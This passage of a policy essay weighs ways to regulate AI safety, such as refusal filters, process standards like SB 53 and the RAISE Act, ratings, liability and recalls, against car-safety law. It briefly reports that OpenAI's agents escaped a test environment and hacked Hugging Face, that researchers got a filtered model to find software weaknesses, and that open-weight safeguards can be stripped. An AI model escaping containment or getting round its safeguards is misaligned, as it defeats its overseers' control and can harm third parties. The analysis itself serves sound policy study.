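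These figures are one developer's measurements of its own filters. They include everything the classifiers blocked, even any dangerous requests, though nearly all of it was probably harmless. Low refusal rates on one subject also do not guarantee good behaviour on another. In its assessment of two models released in June 2026, Anthropic reported very low rates of wrongful refusal on most everyday topics, but some decline in how the models handled conversations about suicide and self-harm.

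Determined users have defeated refusal filters, including strong ones, so developers have to keep updating them.

### What happened when a government objected

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, shows what government pressure can do to a filter. When a request triggers certain safeguards, the system passes it to an older and less capable model instead of refusing. This makes each false positive less costly to the user. Anthropic said at the launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, and that they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions but sometimes caught harmless requests. (A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 percent.)

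Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards offered to selected users. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.

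The models returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that it blocked the technique in question in over 99 percent of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence about misuse in general. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that the new classifier also produced more false positives during routine coding and debugging. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, Anthropic could not have used a favourable technical assessment of the old filter to predict whether the government would accept it.

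Customers, however, pushed for fewer interventions. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's tests. The filter had been catching users' questions about symptoms or lab results. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users would also see roughly 60 percent fewer interventions on cybersecurity. The founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

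Anthropic chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, which had stronger hacking abilities, and accepted that the filter would keep blocking some harmless work. Anthropic still expected fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

The government acted on a missed case, while customers complained about false positives. A regulator who is blamed only for missed cases will probably push a mandated filter towards blocking too much, as seems to have happened in schools. A company can also reduce false positives by letting more dangerous requests through, so anyone judging a filter needs the rates of both false positives and missed cases, measured at the same threshold.

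### Copies that the developer can't control

Users can't remove the classifier when a company runs the model on its own servers, but someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the classifier out and undo the refusal training by changing the model's parameters.

A law could require developers to release open-weight models with refusal training and a classifier. This would help with people who use the model as released, including businesses that don't want an embarrassing chatbot. It would do almost nothing to stop someone who wants dangerous help and either has some technical skill or can find a copy that someone else has altered. The EU's ban on intimate deepfakes reflects this limit, because its test for a general image generator is what people can get from it without significant technical changes.

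How much this gap matters depends on the danger. If a task requires the most capable models and companies offer those only through their own servers, a filter there can delay misuse until an open-weight model catches up. The delay could help if others use it to prepare, for example by patching software. Making fake nude pictures doesn't require the most capable models, so people can already use open ones.

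A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an altered copy can provide less of it. This may work for specialised knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. It works less well for hacking, which uses much the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

### A category, a score or a duty to improve

The simplest law would ban a category of output and leave the method to the developer, roughly as CIPA and the EU's deepfake ban do. No filter is perfect, so a court or regulator eventually has to decide how many failures are too many. CIPA never set that limit, so Norton's filter, which missed more than half of the adult pages, and AOL's, which blocked more than a fifth of the clean ones, could both arguably qualify as technology that filters.

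A law could instead set a score that models must meet on a test. China comes closest to this with TC260-003, a technical standard it issued in 2024 for generative AI services. The standard calls for a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. Using both limits makes sense, because a model that refused everything would meet the first. But the second limit is loose. At 5 percent, a filter would wrongly block 500,000 of every 10 million ordinary requests. The real number would probably be lower, since the test questions deal with sensitive subjects.

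A fixed public test would also lose its value quickly. Suppose a regulator publishes 1,000 dangerous requests and requires a filter to catch 95 percent of them. A developer whose filter catches 80 percent of dangerous requests can train it on the published list until it catches all 1,000, but it may still catch only about 80 percent of requests that aren't on the list. Carmakers likewise built early airbags around a single test dummy, but they had to make an airbag that worked on the dummy, while a filter can pass by memorising the test.

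The obvious remedy is to keep the questions secret and change them often, as Sharma and colleagues did on a small scale when they tested their filter on unfamiliar attempts. But then a company can't check in advance whether it will pass and has to trust the tester, whereas American carmakers can run the government's crash tests themselves. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing the categories, the scoring method and some harmless sample questions. For weapons, it would need some secrecy anyway, because the examiner has to know what a correct answer contains to tell whether a response is dangerous, and publishing that would do the harm the filter is supposed to prevent.

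The third option is a duty to keep improving. A developer would have to look for failures, fix those it finds and keep pace with comparable filters. This suits filters because attackers adapt and costs can fall quickly, as they did between the two Anthropic papers. A legislature that wrote the best figures of January 2025 into law would have had an outdated standard within a year. But "keep improving" is vague, and a company can produce many assessments without making its filter much better. The duty would be easier to enforce if companies also had to report missed cases and false positives from tests that somebody else designed.

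### Who chooses the forbidden topics?

The 2003 library ruling gives a refusal mandate less support than it might appear to. The four justices relied on libraries' long-standing freedom to choose what to stock and on adults' ability to have the filter turned off. They also stressed that CIPA only attached a condition to federal money, so a library that wanted unfiltered access could turn it down. In dissent, Justice Stevens argued that a law penalising libraries for not installing filters would plainly violate the First Amendment right to free speech. The four justices didn't defend such a penalty and replied that CIPA didn't impose one.

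A law that fined AI companies for not filtering would penalize private firms, and their customers usually couldn't ask anyone to turn the filter off. A broad mandate would therefore be hard to defend if American courts treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech, or protect the user's right to receive them. A narrow one might survive. Justice Breyer, who voted to uphold CIPA for separate reasons, asked whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to the law's aims. That test would more easily allow a filter aimed at nerve agents than one aimed at offensive opinions.

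A version of the librarian's switch is possible for AI. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 with some of the safeguards lifted to a small group of people who defend computer systems. This helps people with a good reason to ask avoid being refused, but somebody has to decide who qualifies, and an independent researcher is likely to find it harder to get approval than a large company. Users would also have to identify themselves, whereas a library visitor didn't have to explain why they wanted the filter off.

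A deeper objection is that a filter built for one purpose is easy to extend to others. Sharma and colleagues say a developer can cover a new danger by rewriting the list of rules and retraining the classifier, which they present as an advantage. A government could suppress criticism the same way. The Chinese standard forbids incitement to subvert state power, along with content that most countries would want to block.

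Companies can also misuse the power to restrict a model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it announced hidden safeguards that would make the model less effective for people using it to develop competing AI models. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's estimate that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Anthropic reversed course within days. A mandate could reduce this misuse if it required companies to tell users when a filter has acted, but it could also give companies a legal excuse for refusals that suit their business.

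The best reply to these objections is to keep the mandate narrow. Images of child sexual abuse are the clearest case, because they are illegal in most countries no matter who asks for them, and an ordinary user has no good reason to generate one. A request to find a flaw in a program may come from its owner or from a thief, and the words can be identical, so cybersecurity filters catch a lot of ordinary debugging. Richardson and colleagues' results also support a narrow mandate. Filters set to block only pornography caught nearly as much of it as the strictest settings did, but blocked only a small fraction as much health information.

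Even this category is hard to filter. A filter has to estimate how old a generated person looks, and it shouldn't block a parent's question about a rash or a survivor's account of abuse. Existing systems for finding abuse images mostly match them against known ones, which doesn't help with newly generated ones. Testing the filter is also difficult, because in many countries making such an image is a crime even when the only purpose is to test the model. A legislature that requires the filter would therefore also have to authorise somebody to test it.

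## Are there better tools than requiring a particular device?

None of the main alternatives is better than an equipment mandate in every case, but each can do something that a mandate can't. A process standard can cover dangers that nobody listed in a law. Ratings reward firms for going beyond the legal minimum, lawsuits can address harms that regulators didn't foresee, and a recall can fix a product that passed its tests.

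American car safety combines installation rules with ratings, lawsuits and recalls. American AI law relies mostly on process standards, a few device rules and ordinary lawsuits. The EU can also order companies to withdraw dangerous AI systems, but that power is too new to have a track record.

### A leash instead of a guardrail

In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum make the main argument against fixed device rules for AI. They point out that a guardrail works because engineers know where the road goes, while the uses of AI aren't fixed. One language model can write software, give medical advice and draft a threat. Models also differ in design and training, they change quickly, and their developers know far more about them than a regulator does.

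A sensible-looking rule can therefore fail. Even if a regulator bans developers from using race as a variable, a model may still discriminate by race through postcodes. Coglianese and Crum would instead require each firm to list its system's uses and possible failures, test for them, act on the results, and open its records to auditors. They call this approach a leash because it requires continuing human oversight.

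They don't reject all device rules. They accept that a car's AI-assisted brakes could face a standard test, and that a law might require a chatbot to mention a crisis line when someone asks about self-harm. Watermarking is similarly narrow. Their argument is strong against using device rules for everything a general-purpose model might do, but weak against a rule for one well-understood safeguard.

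One of their examples could support either approach. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing an Arizona road at night. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her correctly. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside review of Uber's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. But the car was a Volvo with automatic emergency braking, which Uber had disabled while its own software was driving. Volvo's later simulations suggested that this system would usually have prevented the crash, and a rule against disabling it would have been much simpler than a better safety plan.

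### When the plan becomes paperwork

Process standards have reduced harm in other industries. Coglianese and Crum cite Lori Bennear's 2007 study of American states that required factories to plan how they would cut pollution. Factories in those states reduced their toxic releases more than factories elsewhere did. Coglianese and Crum also cite a 2017 study by Travis Minor and Matthew Parrett, which found fewer illnesses after the government required juice makers to identify and control hazards in their production.

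The juice rule also requires makers to cut the most relevant germs 100,000-fold, which is a performance standard, so the study does not test planning alone. It is good evidence for combining a plan with a measurable target, which AI process laws mostly lack.

Rules that let companies choose their own precautions can fail, as one did with American gas pipelines. Since the early 2000s, operators have had to assess the risks of pipelines near populated areas and choose inspections suited to those risks. Pacific Gas and Electric had such a programme when one of its pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010, killing eight people. The company's records listed the pipe as seamless, but it had a seam, and a defective weld in that seam failed. Because the records were wrong, the company never planned an inspection that could have found the flaw. The state regulator had audited the programme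 and missed its weaknesses.

The NTSB, which investigates pipeline accidents as well as air crashes, reviewed these programmes nationally in 2015. It found that failures from corrosion and bad welds had stayed low, but found no evidence that incidents overall had declined on the pipelines covered. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may "go through the motions" and that process standards need audits. Judging by San Bruno, auditors probably have to inspect the pipe itself as well as the firm's plan for managing it.

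### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the leading American process standard for advanced AI. Its main requirements, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), are that large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish reports on their models, and report serious incidents to the state. New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the two laws require identical frameworks, and Illinois has passed a similar law.

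The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets developers set the danger level and doesn't require any particular safeguard. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations must explain in a framework how they decide that a model is dangerous and what they will do then. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It doesn't cover capable models trained with less computing power.

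The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. This improves on voluntary promises by making them legally binding. It also encourages companies to promise less, because they then have fewer commitments they could break. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered.

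Supporters see these laws partly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argues that regulating AI too early can entrench bad rules, while waiting can leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and gives the state information to check them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

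But SB 53 failed to produce such evidence in an early case. After OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). New York's definition has a similar gap. A model that escapes its developer's control counts only if it causes death or injury, does catastrophic harm, or deceives the developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. These definitions mostly exclude near misses, from which air accident investigators learn a great deal.

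Late amendments weakened SB 53. According to a California Legislature analysis, they limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

Process standards also need regulators who can tell a good plan from a bad one. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November and was still hiring for it (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A proposed California law, the Assure Act, would put independent safety auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko,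 *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). These auditors could help with the staffing problem if they can test the models themselves and don't depend on the companies for future work.

### Ratings that buyers notice

A crash-test rating gives manufacturers a reason to exceed the legal minimum. Any car that meets a safety standard passes, whether barely or easily, but a rating shows buyers the difference, and manufacturers can advertise a better score. The tester can also raise the requirements without waiting for a legislature.

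The European programme Euro NCAP published its first ratings in 1997. Manufacturers complained that no car could earn four stars, but a Volvo did within months. IIHS found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its original frontal test were 46 percent less likely to die in a real frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Some of that gap may reflect who buys which car, although the study adjusted for factors such as the driver's age and the car's weight.

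Manufacturers also design for the test. In 2012 IIHS began running crash tests in which only the driver's front corner hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one earned a good rating. IIHS then began rating the passenger's side too. A private tester can fix a gap in its tests much faster than NHTSA can rewrite a standard.

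Some organizations already grade AI safety, but there is little sign that their grades influence sales the way crash ratings influence car sales. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, grades language models on how often they give hazardous answers, and keeps some of its questions secret so that developers can't train on them. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices.

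One reason may be that a car's buyer usually rides in it. A chatbot's bad answer may harm someone other than the customer, who may prefer a model that refuses less, as Anthropic found with Fable 5. Euro NCAP had the same problem with pedestrian protection, which it scored separately, so buyers could ignore it. In 2009 it made pedestrian protection part of the overall rating, so a manufacturer that wanted five stars had to protect people outside the car too. An AI rating could similarly combine missed dangers and needless refusals. Large buyers, such as governments and hospitals, could make the rating influential by refusing to buy models with low scores.

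### Making firms pay for harm

Under negligence law, a firm that fails to take a reasonable precaution may have to compensate the people it injures. The judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. A firm should take a precaution when:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident, and L is the loss if it happens. A $2 million safeguard that lowers the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point prevents an expected loss of $5 million, so it is worth buying.

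Lawsuits can push firms to adopt a technology before any regulator requires it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. No law required the radios and few tug owners supplied them, but the court decided that a whole industry can be careless.

Lawsuits may also be prompting chatbot companies to add safeguards. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company over his death. Regulators and journalists were also pressing OpenAI, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuit alone.

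Liability works badly when victims can't trace the harm or the firm can't pay for it. If victims can prove what caused their losses in only a quarter of cases, a $2 million safeguard would save the firm in the example above only $1.25 million in expected damages, so the firm has no financial reason to buy it. The incentive also fails if the firm has only $100 million, because it can't pay the other $400 million in damages. A fake video that thousands of people share anonymously is an example of the first problem, and an AI-assisted pandemic is an example of the second.

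Insurance can help by making firms pay for risk before an accident. An insurer may charge less to a customer with good safeguards or refuse to cover one without them. But insurers need enough past claims to set a price, and there are few for AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use a standard clause that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. Where they use it, AI companies and their customers bear more of the risk themselves. That may make them more careful, but the insurer has no reason to inspect a risk it doesn't cover.

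Meeting a government standard can also limit a manufacturer's liability. American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care rather than a complete defence, but sometimes a federal standard blocks the suit entirely. Alexis Geier was injured in a 1987 Honda and sued the company for not installing an airbag. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected the claim because the 1984 rule had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic belts. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a suit over a seat with only a lap belt, although the standard permitted one, because giving manufacturers that choice was not an important aim of the rule.

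A weak AI standard could therefore leave people worse off than no standard, if a company's compliance blocks injured people's claims against it. The RAISE Act avoids this by leaving existing legal remedies in place, though it doesn't let injured people sue over violations of the Act itself.

### Fixing a product that met the standard

NHTSA can order a recall when a car has a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, even if the car meets every standard. This is how American law deals with products like Takata's airbag inflators, which worked when new but became deadly with age. Manufacturers usually start the recall themselves, partly because they know the agency could order one.

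Recalls also suit software. In 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after an update caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking in some of them. No federal standard for automatic braking existed then, so the cars hadn't violated one. Tesla sent the repair over the internet, which avoided the usual problem of owners never bringing the car in. But a recall still happens only after a product has gone wrong and somebody has noticed the pattern.

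An AI company can repair or withdraw a model on its own servers just as quickly, but few regulators can order it to. New York's law lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, and SB 53 also relies on them. Neither law gives the state a power like NHTSA's to order defects fixed.

The EU's AI Act comes closer. National authorities can require changes to a high-risk AI system that complies with the Act but still endangers people, though the main rules for those systems don't start until December 2027. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

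Other regulators have used laws written for different purposes. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy in 2023, and OpenAI restored it about a month later after making changes. The US order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was an export control. Withdrawal was technically easy, but export controls are a poor substitute for a recall law because they govern who may receive a technology and don't require the government to show that a product is defective or to define what would count as a repair.

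Several American politicians now want developers to build in a "kill switch". SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required one. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that Newsom asked experts to consider the idea in September 2026. Two months later he was promoting it as a way to halt dangerous releases, according to LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Spangler describes a bill in Congress that would make developers "maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system.

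Requiring a kill switch is itself an equipment mandate, and the switch would be useful only if someone had clear authority to use it. Neither a kill switch nor a recall can reach copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

### What a device rule does better

Device rules are easier to check than any of these alternatives. An inspector can measure the size of a Chinese AI label, but judging whether a company has taken catastrophic risk seriously requires expertise, access and time. A small company may also find it cheaper to install a standard watermark than to run a risk-management programme.

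A device rule can also cover firms that the other tools barely affect. An obscure app that makes fake nude pictures may have no reputation to protect, too little money to pay damages, and revenue far below SB 53's threshold. California's watermark law originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, but since SB 1000 amended it in September 2026, it has also covered smaller systems available to the public in California. The state would still have difficulty enforcing that law against an anonymous foreign developer, but it could at least identify a violation without reading a safety plan.

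A shared minimum standard matters for large companies too. If one developer adds a watermark that customers dislike, it may lose them to a competitor that doesn't add one. A rule that applies to every developer removes that disadvantage. Ratings can't do this when customers prefer the less safe product. For the same reason, a star rating for truckers' electronic logs would probably not have stopped the fraud.

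### How the tools work together

Cars are safer partly because each tool covers a different kind of failure.

| What goes wrong | Tool for cars in the US | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A firm leaves out a known safeguard | Installation rule | Marking rules in the EU, California and China |
| Firms stop at the legal minimum | Crash-test ratings | Some graded tests, with little visible effect on buyers |
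| A safeguard passes its test but fails in use | Defect investigation and recall | Withdrawal powers in the EU; none in SB 53 or the RAISE Act |
| The danger is one that no rule mentions | Lawsuits and defect investigation | Lawsuits and process standards |

The tools also complement one another. Ratings show regulators what manufacturers can already achieve, as IIHS's tests did for automatic braking, and regulators can then write a standard that requires it of every manufacturer. Complaints and recalls reveal problems that the standard's test missed, and lawsuits can uncover internal documents that a company would not have published. For AI, incident reports under a process standard could similarly show which safeguards are reliable enough to require, but only if the law counts near misses as incidents.

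In the United States, politics could prevent AI regulation from developing this way. NHTSA sets vehicle standards and runs recalls nationwide, while most of the new AI duties come from states. A December 2025 order by President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and the White House told Spangler that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation. A single national standard would be simpler for companies. But if the federal government overrode the state laws without replacing them, Americans would have to rely mainly on lawsuits, which work worst for the largest and least traceable harms.
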